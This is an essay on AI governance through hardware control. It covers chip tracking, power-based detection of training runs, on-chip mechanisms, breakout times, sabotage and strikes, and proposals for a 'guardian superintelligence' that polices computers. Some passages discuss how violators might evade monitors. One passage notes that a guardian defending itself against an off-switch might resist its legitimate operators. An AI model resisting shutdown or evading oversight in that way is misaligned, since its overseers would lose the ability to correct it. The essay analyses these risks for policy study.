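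The estimate ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on the method, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's acceleration might instead be the same change that OpenAI went through a year earlier. OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models and AI agents were still too weak to help much.

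Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the finding as evidence against the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power will hold back AI-driven research, but thinks a shortage could still do so later. It could hold back a secret project more than Anthropic, because a project with 16 H100s lacks the large clusters Anthropic can use to test the ideas its models generate.

Scher and colleagues designed their agreement to stop progress before anyone built a system that could automate AI research. In 2025 they assumed that existing models could not do this, so they allowed people to keep running them. A twofold speed-up is well short of full automation. But Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can substantially help to develop a directly harmful model, and some models of late 2026 may already qualify. Negotiators adopting the draft now would have to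 decide whether to also control the chips that run those models.

A dangerous system needs few chips, and the number is falling, since *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that better algorithms cut the cost of running a model at a given level of performance by a factor of about three each year.

### Do hardware limits need limits on research?

Barnett concludes that governments would need some restrictions on AI research to restrain progress for more than a few months. The projection supports the need for such restrictions, though not always the timescale of a few months. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think it could take decades to learn how to build superintelligence safely, but even at 1.9-fold a year, the 10^24 limit in the example fails in about seven years.

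A cap on computation probably already restricts research into gains that appear only at scale, because that research depends on large experiments. It does less to restrict work on better data, whose effects Patel and Han could measure with tiny models, or on a brain-like algorithm, which a small group might work out on paper.

Others doubt that research limits could work. Barnett acknowledges that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and that states may not let inspectors into classified programmes. Fairly few people can advance the frontier, which makes a secret programme easier to notice, but that advantage disappears if AI systems can do the research. At best, research limits keep the required computation from falling further, so a blocker who waits until 16 chips are enough would gain very little from them.

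## Is it enough to watch the hardware, or must it be switched off or destroyed?

A blocker who acts while dangerous systems still need large clusters must decide how much hardware to leave running. Chip factories could stop, cap their output, or keep working while inspectors track every chip. Owners of installed chips could destroy them, switch them off, or keep using them under supervision. The milder options let people keep using AI, but they are harder to verify and leave a violator closer to a dangerous system.

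### Tracking, capping or halting production

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists the tools that a worldwide halt might need and grades their readiness. "High" means that no technological hurdle remains, "medium" means that real-world use would take significant effort, and "low" means that nobody has a working prototype. The table applies these grades to the three ways of controlling a fab.

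| Control | What inspectors have to establish | Readiness of the main tools |
|---|---|---|
| Track every chip | Each AI chip reaches an approved data centre | High for tracking shipments, medium for inspecting fabs |
| Cap output | The same, and total output stays under the limit | Medium |
| Halt production | The fab is idle and nobody is building another | High |

Shutting down a whole fab is the most drastic control and the easiest to check. Satellite images and electricity records can show whether a fab is running, so rival states could each confirm a shutdown without sending anyone inside. But if a fab that also makes phone and PC processors stays open, satellite images can't show whether it has stopped making AI chips. To keep phone production going, a blocker would need inspectors in the fabs.

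The MIRI draft lets its governing council, initially the United States and China, cap the number of AI chips made each year. Scher and colleagues want the cap to leave room for replacing old chips and some expansion, but they give no figure. If 9 per cent of a stock of 38 million H100-equivalents failed each year, replacing them would take about 3.4 million a year. The world now adds roughly 3 million a month, so a cap at replacement level would cut output by about 90 per cent. If smugglers diverted 1 per cent of output, the hidden stock would then grow by 34,000 H100-equivalents a year instead of 360,000. The cap would have to limit computing power, because factories could get around a limit on the number of chips by making more powerful ones.

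Barnett and colleagues make a stronger case for a complete moratorium. They argue that the hardware needed for dangerous AI may not exist yet, and cite forecasts that the world's AI computing power would grow a hundredfold by 2030. If governments stopped production soon enough, they might delay dangerous AI by decades, perhaps without controlling existing chips or research. That estimate looks too optimistic if research continues. If better algorithms cut the computation needed threefold each year, they would make up for the missing hundredfold growth in hardware in a little over four years, or in about seven if the yearly cut were 1.9-fold. A moratorium would also slow research that depends on ever larger experiments, but this effect would have to be very large to extend the delay to decades.

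Only two of the eight plans that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include production caps, while seven rely on inspectors in data centres. Most planners evidently prefer monitoring how chips are used to limiting how many are made.

### How inspectors could recognise training

The MIRI draft allows people to run existing models but bans large training runs, so inspectors have to tell the two apart. One way is to measure power use. In each training step, a chip runs the model forward on some data, works backward to calculate how each weight should change, and then updates the weights. Running an existing model involves only the forward step. The speed of the update depends mostly on the memory, so the processor is less busy during it and briefly draws less power.

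In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. A classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models it was not trained on.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried a method that needs no examples of training. The inspector first records the chip doing its permitted work and later flags anything that looks different. On one H200, this flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained training. When it ran continuously, it caught all 188 training episodes, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a site with 100,000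 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would have to look for alarms on many chips at once, since a large training run uses many chips in step. However, Kimpson tested only one chip and a very small model.

One power meter could also monitor a whole building. In a large training run, all the chips calculate and then exchange their results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program that tracks this rhythm as it drifts, using only two meter readings a second. In simulated data, when the operator did nothing to hide the training, the program detected at least 96 per cent of runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. That means about three false alarms a day per building, and other work with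 a similar rhythm would also set it off. Nobody has yet published a test on a real facility.

These results are better than earlier writers expected. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart thought it would probably be difficult to classify work by its power use if the operator was a government determined to cheat. In April 2026, Ansari found no published false-alarm rates. The new experiments make power measurement a promising first check, but inspectors would also need other evidence, because a government planning a forbidden run would have good reason to disguise it.

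Network traffic can provide some evidence of what chips are being used for. Chips that train a model together exchange huge amounts of data, while a chatbot mostly receives and sends text. Inspectors can measure how much data passes through a cable without reading the data.

### Rerunning declared work

For a more thorough check, the data centre's operator keeps a register of every job, including its code, its data and the chips it used. Inspectors rerun a sample of the jobs on other machines and compare the results. They then add up the verified chip-hours and work out whether the unverified ones would be enough for a forbidden run.

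If inspectors can account for 99 per cent of the chip-hours at a site with 10,000 H100s, the other 1 per cent is equivalent to 100 chips working full-time, enough to reach the draft's limit in 117 days. Inspectors would have to account for 99.84 per cent to reduce the unexplained work to what 16 chips can do.

The operator must also hand over code and data that may contain trade secrets, private conversations or military information. Scher and Thiergart therefore want the reruns to happen in a data centre that both sides trust, which they call "a tall order".

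Scher and colleagues want inspectors to have continuous physical access to the chips until better tools exist. Nuclear inspections provide a precedent. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals, and the United States keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant. Posting two inspectors at each of the estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts would take at most 2,650 people, not counting shifts and support staff. Doing the same at the 10,000 to 30,000 sites above 100 kilowatts would take up to 60,000, which is a good reason to move small clusters into larger buildings.

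Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it is much harder to verify that an existing model is not doing dangerous work, such as AI research, than to check that nobody is training a new one. Models now appear to be speeding up such research, and inspectors can't tell from a power meter whether a model is writing code for an online shop or for a better training method. They might therefore have to examine what people ask models to do.

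### Limiting the connections between chips

A blocker can also make large training runs impractical by restricting how chips communicate. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a group of 128 chips with fast links to each other but only a very slow connection to the outside. The slow connection would carry the text that users send and receive, but not the much larger volume of data that several groups would have to exchange to train a model together.

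Suppose that such a group produces 250,000 tokens a second. At about four bytes each, that takes 1 megabyte a second. To train a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 jointly with other groups in the ordinary way, it would have to send and receive about 5.4 terabytes at every step:

5.4 × 10^12 bytes ÷ 10^6 bytes per second = 5.4 × 10^6 seconds, or 62 days per step.

A limit like this restricts the size of a training run but doesn't prevent training. A group of 128 H100s on its own could reach 10^24 FLOP in about three months but would need 25 years to reach 10^26. Connection limits would therefore work well under one of the laxer plans, but the MIRI limit requires much smaller groups or additional checks.

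Scher and Thiergart think that operators could introduce these limits with minor changes to existing equipment, as long as inspectors have access to the site. Ansari is more doubtful that the limits will stay effective, since decentralised training needs less and less communication. Nobody has published an analysis of how low the limit would have to be to stop frontier training without also stopping legitimate scientific computing.

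### Controls built into the chip

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature in or attached to a chip that reports, limits or blocks its use. If such mechanisms worked reliably, chips could stay where they are and far fewer inspectors would be needed.

On-chip metering counts the operations a chip performs. The H100 already has counters that do this, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, not for oversight. Ansari describes a proposal to spread 10,000 small security blocks across a chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would use about half a per cent of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Each block would hold an allowance that runs down as the chip works.

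Offline licensing adds a penalty when a chip's licence runs out. A regulator issues a digitally signed licence for a certain amount of use, and the chip checks the signature itself, so it doesn't need a permanent connection to the regulator. In one design, the chip falls to 1 per cent of its normal speed when the licence expires. Intel already uses similar technology to sell processors with features that stay locked until the customer pays, though those customers have much less reason to cheat.

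Location reporting relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question and measures how long the answer takes:

maximum distance = speed of light × response time ÷ 2

If a chip's reply reaches a server within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from that server. Several servers together can narrow down its position. A network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years, according to an estimate that Ansari cites. The network would show that a chip had left the country, but not what its owner was doing with it.

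Ansari rated 20 mechanisms, including these, on a four-point scale. Some appear more than once because a simple version is closer to use than one that could withstand a hostile government.

| Rating | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud companies' billing records; recognising training at cooperative sites; rough power monitoring; analysis of trade data; physical inspections; refusing cloud customers; export controls; licences based on developers' reports |
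| Near-term (engineering, but no basic research) | Identity checks on cloud customers; location reporting by software; chip registries; recognising training at uncooperative sites; proof of a chip's identity and software using existing security features; outside limits on networking; full control of the chipmaking supply chain |
| Needs research and development | On-chip metering; secure proof of what a chip is running; cryptographic proof of how a model was trained; a tamper-resistant supervising processor; proof of a chip's identity that withstands state attacks; off-switches in the hardware; remote disabling; licences enforced by the chip |
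| Speculative | Training that starts only when several governments approve it cryptographically; networking limits built into chips; political acceptance of remote disabling |

The mechanisms that a treaty between rivals most needs are mostly in the third row. These ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, and secret government projects may be further along. Barnett and colleagues are more optimistic about controls at the data-centre level, including connection limits, and rate their readiness as high. But they agree with Ansari that nobody has working prototypes of the on-chip mechanisms.

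Ansari uses an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop these mechanisms. New chips would then need another four years to become widespread enough. If work began now, the mechanisms would be in general use between 2032 and 2034. That may be too late, because Ansari suggests that chipmaking could become too dispersed for anyone to impose such features by about 2032, or 2036 in a more favourable case. If the computation needed for a dangerous system falls threefold each year, it would also have dropped at least 400-fold by the time the mechanisms were in general use.

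Adding devices to existing chips would be faster. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip and monitors or restricts what it does. They think engineers could design and test it in less than two years. Scher and colleagues expect that installing such devices could take another one to two years if inspectors already knew where the chips were.

### Tamper-proof and tamper-evident

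A tamper-proof device would keep working as intended whatever its owner did to it. That standard is extremely hard to meet when the owner keeps the chip, especially if the owner is a government with its own semiconductor laboratories. A tamper-evident device only has to show afterwards that someone interfered with it, as a broken seal does.

Ansari considers tamper evidence the right standard for a treaty. Companies would mostly comply if cheating left them worse off than obeying, and a state would have to alter thousands of chips without leaving a trace inspectors could find in order to cheat. The IAEA's seals work on the same principle.

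The comparison has a weakness, because evidence of tampering helps only if someone sees it in time. An inspector who finds a broken seal after a month may still be able to stop a slow weapons programme, but 10,000 H100s can exceed the MIRI limit in 28 hours. Tamper-evident chips would therefore need continuous camera surveillance, or a device that raises the alarm or disables the chip when someone opens it.

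Disabling chips remotely also raises a political problem, because whoever controls the licences can switch off another country's computers. At present, the United States would most likely hold that power. The IAEA has no comparable power over nuclear plants. Ansari mentions proposals to require the consent of several governments, but nobody has worked one out in detail.

### Switching chips off

When inspectors can't verify what a site's chips are doing, the MIRI draft requires the owner to switch them off and lets inspectors check continuously that they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten regard this as the reliable fallback, because an operator can cut the power to every chip in a building from one place.

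Switching chips off is also much easier to verify. The chips in a 10,000-H100 site draw about 7 megawatts at full load and almost nothing when they are off, so inspectors don't have to interpret patterns or see any secret code. This makes it useful for military sites whose owners refuse to reveal what they compute. The draft lets such sites use less intrusive checks, and if those don't satisfy the other side, the owner can still prove that the chips are idle.

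But the owner can turn the chips back on. Short of destroying them, Scher and colleagues suggest moving important data centres to third countries, which could confiscate the hardware if its owner left the agreement. American and Chinese officials could also install kill switches in each other's clusters, so that either side could permanently disable the other's chips.

Destruction is the most lasting form of control. Under the draft, a broken chip counts as a working one until inspectors have certified its destruction, and owners may not sell its parts without permission. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention set a precedent by declaring 97 production facilities and verifiably destroying most of them. Replacing the world's stock of chips would cost about $1.2 trillion at 2025 prices for the H100, though newer chips provide the same computing power for less. A blocker can destroy only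 the chips it has found, and doing so makes any hidden cluster more valuable to its owner.

### How much time each option buys

Breakout time is how long a violator needs to build a forbidden system after deciding to. Suppose a dangerous system takes 10^26 FLOP and the violator uses 100,000 H100s, which can do the computation in about 12 days. The table shows how long the violator would need before starting the computation. The last row is Scher and colleagues' estimate, and the others are rough guesses based on how long it takes to restart or make chips.

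| What the blocker leaves | What the violator has to do | Time before the run can start |
|---|---|---|
| Working chips under supervision | Expel the inspectors | Hours or days |
| Chips that are switched off | Restore power and cooling, repair faults | Days or weeks |
| No chips, but working fabs | Make new chips and build a cluster | Six months to a year |
| No chips and no chip supply chain | Rebuild the industry | A decade or more |

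Destroying the chips but keeping the fabs causes only a limited delay, most of which is the months that each wafer spends in production. With a perfect yield, 100,000 H100s take only about 1,600 wafers, a small fraction of a large fab's monthly output. Closing only the fabs does nothing to stop a violator who already has a cluster.

To get the decade in the last row, a blocker would have to close the 5 nm plants and also shut or closely inspect many of the factories that supply the car and electronics industries, because older chips could work too.

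These times don't include research. If the agreement had stopped work on AI for years, a violator might need months to choose and test a design, or might already have done so in secret. A training run can take less than two weeks, so secret preparation matters most if the blocker leaves the chips working.

Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips but chose monitoring. They think inspectors can track chips and verify their use, so the extra breakout time from destroying them is not clearly worth losing all AI services. Monitoring also gives countries a reason to join, because members can keep using and buying chips. Wide membership may make the agreement more effective than a stricter one that countries refuse to sign.

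The case against relying on monitoring is that it can alert a blocker to a violation but cannot stop it. An owner who expels the inspectors still has a working cluster and can use it immediately. The draft's procedures are also slow. A country accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. A large cluster could finish a forbidden run in that time. Inspecting a suspected site requires the agreement of every member of the governing council, so the United States or China could veto an inspection on its own territory.

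Letting hardware run under supervision is reasonable while a forbidden system would take months of computation. If it takes days, a blocker can't count on responding in time, and keeping most large clusters switched off, by installing kill switches or removing parts, looks safer. Governments that act late might have little choice but to switch hardware off. Barnett and colleagues describe a plan in which leaders who act only after AI has done serious harm first shut down the dangerous systems, then permit whatever work they can verify.

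### Forcing others to comply

The MIRI draft's first response to a country that refuses is trade and financial sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If those fail or time is short, any member may take "Protective Actions", which include sabotage by hacking, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. The member must act only as a last resort, limit harm to civilians, publish its reasons and stop once the threat has ended. Members with credible evidence can act without waiting for the complaints procedure, so the threat of force is the draft's main answer to a fast breakout.

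Scher and colleagues cite attacks on nuclear programmes as precedents. The Stuxnet computer worm, reportedly an American and Israeli project, destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010. In June 2025 Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and the United States joined in nine days later. The two countries still thought bombing necessary 15 years after Stuxnet, which suggests that sabotage delays a programme without ending it. A nine-day gap between strikes would also be too long against a cluster that could finish its run in less than a day and a half.

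The choice of target depends on how close the violator is to AGI. Destroying a data centre can stop a training run in progress, but the owner may have other data centres. Damaging a fab takes longer to have an effect, but repairs could take years. An agreement that gathers chips in declared buildings makes them easier to disable, which strengthens deterrence. That vulnerability also gives governments a reason not to join, or to keep a reserve of chips that nobody can bomb.

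In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed a version without a treaty, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. As Barnett and colleagues summarise it, states would deter each other from building destabilising AI by threatening to sabotage the attempt. The strategy also includes export controls and better protection of models and algorithms, to keep them from terrorists and other rogue actors.

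This approach doesn't require rivals to trust each other or admit foreign inspectors. But each must be able to see how far the other has got, and they must roughly agree on what would provoke an attack. The trigger is clearer in nuclear deterrence, since nobody mistakes a nuclear strike for something else. A large training run looks much the same from outside whether it will produce a better chatbot or a superintelligence, so a state might attack a harmless project or wait too long to stop a dangerous one.

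Both plans risk a war between nuclear powers. If the United States fired missiles at a Chinese data centre, or China at an American one, the country attacked could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Sabotage by hacking is less provocative but less certain to work. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such actions could escalate a conflict, and their draft agreement obliges members not to retaliate against measured ones. But a government that had just broken the agreement to build a superintelligence would be unlikely to feel bound by that clause, and countries outside the agreement never accepted it.

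Whether the strikes are worth the risk depends on what one thinks would happen without them. Scher and colleagues believe that a superintelligence built too early would probably kill everyone, so they can accept some risk of war to prevent one. Someone who thinks that very unlikely would see the strikes as the greater danger. Force also works better against a small country with one large data centre than against the United States or China, which have many and can strike back.

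## How far would a guardian superintelligence's control of hardware have to reach?

Governments that bomb data centres risk a war, often can't tell what a cluster is computing, and may act too late. A guardian superintelligence could handle all three problems better, but it would have to deal with the same hardware as anyone else trying to stop a rival AGI. The more reliably it has to prevent rivals, the closer its control comes to reaching private computers.

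### What the original proposals ask for

The smallest task for a guardian superintelligence appears in Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *AGI Ruin* (2022). Yudkowsky argues that the first people to control a powerful AGI would have to use it for a "pivotal act", a single large action that stops everyone else from building an uncontrolled one. His usual example is "burn all GPUs", the graphics processors that include both gaming cards and Nvidia's AI chips. Microscopic machines would find and destroy them across the world, including in people's homes.

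Yudkowsky uses destroying all GPUs as a mild overestimate of the power a guardian would need. He doesn't advocate it, and he thinks hunting down the GPUs would be needlessly difficult to make safe. Taken literally, the example would miss Google's AI chips, which aren't GPUs, and working chip factories could supply a new cluster within a year. To have a lasting effect, the guardian would also have to disable the factories or keep watch afterwards.

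In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Goertzel (2011) proposed an "AI Nanny" about as far above humans as humans are above apes. It would be connected to worldwide surveillance and control a huge number of robots, along with robot factories, self-driving cars and the automation systems of buildings. It would prevent technologies that threatened its other goals, help to end disease and scarcity, and hand over to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. Goertzel doesn't list the hardware it would control, but with these powers it could reach almost any computer. His 2012 journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also considers a permanent version that would prevent dramatically superhuman AI.

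Goertzel calls the idea odious and compares it to government, but suspects it may be the best option available. He describes the essay as a "call to brains", an invitation to analyse the idea and look for alternatives.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes mass surveillance run by states with help from AI. He asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could not have confiscated materials that were already everywhere, so they would have had to watch people. In his "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software scans for suspicious activity, and human officers decide whether to intervene. The authorities wouldn't need to break encryption, because they could see what people type and what appears on their screens. Bostrom calculates that at $140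 per person per year, the system would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP.

Readers disagree about whether Bostrom wants mass surveillance. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* insists that he calls it necessary only in a specific scenario, a biological weapon that one person could use to kill billions. Bostrom goes somewhat further in his own paper. He counts the possibility of such inventions as a considerable reason to build up surveillance, but does not say whether it outweighs the reasons against.

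The most far-reaching guardian is the "Sysop", which *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) describes as an operating system for all the matter in the Solar System. In a mailing-list message, *Re: Sysop vs. Liberty* (2001), Yudkowsky explained that every tool and spacecraft would be made of matter under the Sysop's control, and the tools would produce more such matter. People would notice the control only if they tried to harm someone. Unmodified human bodies could probably stay outside the system.

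Yudkowsky wanted a single guardian because he thought a world with many independent superintelligences would eventually produce an aggressive one, just as anyone who keeps turning over cards will reach the ace of spades. The Sysop would also stop people from creating an AI on a home computer to torment it. This was his personal prediction of what a benevolent superintelligence would choose. In another message, he said he expected such a system to drop the arrangement if it proved unnecessary.

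### What changes when the blocker is superintelligent

A guardian would improve detection most where human investigators run out of time. They can't follow every resale of a few dozen chips, but a guardian could compare all the sales records, electricity bills and shipping documents it had access to. It would still get false alarms. The world has roughly 10 billion phones and PC graphics processors, so one false alarm a day per million devices would mean 10,000 a day. The guardian could check them all quickly, but it would have to search the devices of people who had done nothing wrong.

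Even a superintelligence would need evidence to find a hidden chip. A chip that is switched off gives off no signal, and a single H100 at full load uses less electricity than a kettle. If the owner bought it before anyone kept records and keeps it offline, a physical search may be the only way to find it. One H100 would need 32 years to reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP, so a single hidden chip matters little as long as dangerous systems need that much computation. If 10^22 FLOP were enough, the same chip could finish in four months.

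A guardian could also respond much faster than the MIRI draft's complaints procedure, which can take longer than a large cluster needs to finish a forbidden run. The guardian might decide what to do within seconds, but it would need a way to act at the site, such as a switch, a robot or software on the machine. To respond quickly everywhere, it would have to put those means in place everywhere beforehand.

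Finally, a guardian would need less consent than inspectors would under the MIRI draft, which would let China or the United States veto an inspection on its own territory. Goertzel thinks that either the most powerful governments would have to install the Nanny together, or one party would do it without asking the others. He would give the Nanny a strong inhibition against actions that a strong majority of humans would oppose, but a measure that 55 per cent opposed might still go ahead.

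These advantages are worth having only if the guardian does what its makers intended. *AGI Ruin* argues that no AI is both weak enough to be safe without special precautions and strong enough to prevent all rivals, because a system that could destroy the world's GPUs would have to be intelligent enough to kill everyone. The encyclopedia entry *Nanny AI* reports a similar objection from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who think a safe Nanny would require solutions to most of the problems of building a fully benevolent superintelligence. If they are right, building a Nanny first would gain little time, because its makers would already have solved most of the problems it was meant to allow time for. Goertzel disagrees. He thinks a moderately superhuman system with fixed goals is much easier to build than one that keeps its goals while it repeatedly redesigns itself.

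### The guardian's own hardware

A guardian has to run on chips, so it can't get rid of them all. Participants in the mailing-list discussion were already disagreeing in 2001 about how many it would need. In *Re: Sysop vs. Liberty*, Fehlinger (2001) argued that a Sysop would have to out-think any group of its users acting together, and so would have to grow as they did. Another participant, in *Re: Post Singularity Earth*, guessed that it would consume about 90 per cent of available resources because it would have to simulate what everyone might do. Yudkowsky asked for the numbers behind such claims.

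A rough calculation with present-day technology shows how much depends on how closely the guardian watches. Suppose that it monitors 10 billion devices with a small language model of 8 billion parameters, which takes about 1.6 × 10^10 operations to read one token. If it reads one token per second from each device, it needs

10^10 devices × 1 token per second × 1.6 × 10^10 operations = 1.6 × 10^20 FLOP per second.

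Reading one token per second from each device would take about 320,000 H100s running at half their peak speed, less than 1 per cent of the estimated world stock of 38 million H100-equivalents. Reading 100 tokens per second would take 32 million H100s, or 84 per cent of the stock. A guardian could avoid most of this computation by monitoring only powerful machines, or by running the monitoring software on the devices themselves, though the software would use half the memory of a phone with 8 GB.

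Those chips would wear out. At the 9 per cent yearly failure rate used earlier for hidden stockpiles, 320,000 H100s would need about 29,000 replacements a year. The guardian would therefore have to keep at least one chip supply chain working, or store enough spares to last its mandate.

The guardian's own data centres would also need especially strong protection, because a thief who copied its weights and changed its goals would have a rival superintelligence without doing a large training run. Goertzel accepts that the developers might secretly make his proposed guardian, the AI Nanny, obey them alone. He recommends building it through an open, international and democratic process to make this less likely.

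People might want an off-switch in case the guardian went wrong, but anyone planning a rival would want to use it too. A guardian that defended itself against them might also resist its legitimate operators. Goertzel answers "Oops" to the objection that someone might notice a fatal flaw only after the Nanny has taken over, and he has no solution for it.

### A ladder of mandates

A guardian doesn't have to start with everyone's phone. The table sets out four mandates, each of which includes the ones above it.

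| What the guardian controls | Rivals it stops | What it intrudes on | What would force the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines and fabs | Countries and companies that don't yet have enough chips | A small number of companies and their host governments | Chips already sold are enough for a dangerous system |
| Large data centres, above about 10,000 H100s | Leading AI companies and openly run state projects | Trade secrets, cloud customers' data, military sites | Smaller clusters are enough |
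| Every AI chip | Hidden state projects, smugglers, small companies, university groups | Laboratories, small businesses, people with a server at home | Gaming cards are enough, or someone publishes a dangerous model |
| General-purpose computers, consoles and phones | Individuals and volunteer networks | Nearly everyone's work and private life | People can make computers outside the controlled factories |

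Any guardian would probably have to go beyond the first step immediately because of the chips already installed. The MIRI draft goes only partway through the third step, since it leaves sets of up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored. Yudkowsky's Sysop goes beyond the fourth. If people could build computers from raw matter, controlling existing devices would no longer be enough.

A finished model needs far fewer chips to run than it took to train. If someone trained a dangerous model in a large data centre and published it, a guardian would therefore have to go straight from monitoring data centres to monitoring private machines. The best way to keep private computers free of that monitoring is to prevent the training run.

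Some measures fall between the last two steps. Barnett suggests limiting how much memory an unmonitored cluster may have, or asking internet providers to look for the traffic patterns of decentralised training, though skilled offenders might disguise them. A memory limit would leave most people unaffected. If 3 per cent of the 200 million desktop graphics cards have at least 24 GB of memory, the minimum for the Pluralis training run, the guardian would have to deal with about 6 million cards instead of 10 billion devices, plus the few personal computers with very large main memories.

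### Does control have to keep expanding?

The argument that it does has four premises:

1. The guardian must keep the chance of a rival superintelligence close to zero for as long as its mandate lasts.
2. The computation needed to build a rival keeps falling.
3. It will eventually fall within reach of private devices.
4. From then on, only control of those devices can keep the chance close to zero.

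If all four are true, the guardian must end up controlling everyone's computers. Atkins (2001) made an early version of this argument in *Re: Sysops and enlightened despots*. He argued that the threat from people with AI and nanotechnology grows as they become more capable, and that the only stable outcomes are a Sysop or "total death". Sandberg replied that "Stable states are dead states". Barnett draws a different conclusion from the same trend. He expects that if one consumer graphics card were enough to train a dangerous model, governments could probably no longer restrain AI by controlling computing hardware.

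**Must the risk be close to zero?** Small yearly risks add up over a long mandate. With a 1-in-1,000 chance of a rival each year, the chance of at least one over Goertzel's 200 years is

1 − 0.999^200 ≈ 18 per cent.

To keep the total risk at 1 per cent over 200 years, the guardian would have to reduce the yearly risk to about 1 in 20,000. Over 20 years, a yearly risk of 1 in 2,000 would be enough. A shorter mandate therefore lets the guardian leave more devices alone for the same total risk.

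The acceptable risk also depends on what a rival could do. A rival trained on a gaming card would face a guardian with hundreds of thousands of times as much computing power, and the guardian might be able to contain it. The guardian could then focus on preventing harm instead of stopping every rival from existing. For example, Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody needs a private DNA synthesis machine. Such controls would protect against dangerous systems even on computers nobody had found.

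A guardian can't rely on containing rivals after they appear if attack is much easier than defence. Yudkowsky wrote in 2001 that either could be easier at the limits of technology. In *AGI Ruin* he describes an AGI that persuades someone to mix proteins ordered online, which then form microscopic factories. If a small rival could do that before the guardian noticed, containing it afterwards wouldn't be enough.

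The computation needed to build an AGI will probably keep falling for as long as people keep improving algorithms. AGI Ruin concludes that restraint by the leading developers only delays the danger unless progress in both hardware and software stops completely. A guardian could try to stop algorithms from improving by policing research, and might then be able to leave private devices alone. But it would have to watch what people study and publish, and someone could still work out a better algorithm on paper.

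In Bostrom's nuclear story, the physicist Leo Szilard has discovered the easy bomb and must persuade colleagues to stop publishing on the subject. They may ignore him unless he explains why, but explaining would spread the secret. A guardian would have the same problem whenever it banned a specific line of research, because people could infer from the ban where to look.

Freezing research also conflicts with Goertzel's purpose for the Nanny, which is to give humanity up to 200 years of protected research into how to create superintelligence well. That research could reduce the computation a rival needs. In the earlier example of a system that needs 10^26 FLOP today, if the requirement fell only 1.9-fold a year, one gaming card would be enough after about 17 years, ignoring memory. The Nanny might then have to control private computers for most of its term, or keep the research inside a few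 supervised institutions.

Nobody knows whether private devices will ever be powerful enough for a dangerous AI. Such a system might always need more memory than a phone or gaming card has, however good the algorithms become. But Yudkowsky argued in 2001 that more computing power makes up for less skill, so a good hacker could eventually build an AI, and someone might even create one by accident. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts the more general claim that technology is making the world increasingly vulnerable to small groups. The projections for a single gaming card are too uncertain to justify controlling every device now, but they are a good reason to keep measuring what small machines can do.

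A guardian might not have to control every device. It could instead act only on evidence of an AGI project, much as police investigate a suspect. This works well if a project needs many people or a year of computation, but badly against one person with a good algorithm and a gaming PC, because the PC looks much the same from outside whether it is training a model or running a game. Bostrom worries about people who would destroy civilisation on purpose, but someone could also build a dangerous AGI out of curiosity, believing it to be safe.

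Waiting for evidence also requires preparation because, as Bostrom points out, a reliable surveillance system would take many years to build, while the warning might come only hours or days before a disaster. He considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly unused. He admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", which the next government could switch on. As a safeguard, the system could require several independent parties to agree before anyone used it.

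A guardian could also restrict devices without watching their owners, which would be far less intrusive than reading everyone's screen. Game consoles already block software that their makers haven't approved, and new graphics cards could in principle be built not to work in large training runs, without reporting anything. But nobody has shown how to make such a restriction withstand a determined owner, and devices sold earlier wouldn't have it.

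A time limit would reduce the total risk, as the calculation shows, but only if it holds. Goertzel suggests that if the hard problems remain unsolved after 200 years, people could launch the Nanny again for another couple of hundred. Barnett and Scher would end their proposed halt on AI development when the field has justified confidence that it can continue safely, which might take decades. That condition is sensible for safety, but people would not know when they would get their privacy back.

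### Is monitoring private computers wrong even if it works?

In *Sysop vs. Liberty*, Worley (2001) objected that a Sysop would stop him from doing as he liked with his own machines. He would rather live free at the risk of destruction than safely in a cage. Yudkowsky's standing challenge to such critics, quoted by Fehlinger, was to name one concrete thing they should be able to do that a Sysop would forbid. He thought nobody would lose any freedom worth having if the Sysop prevented only violence and abuse.

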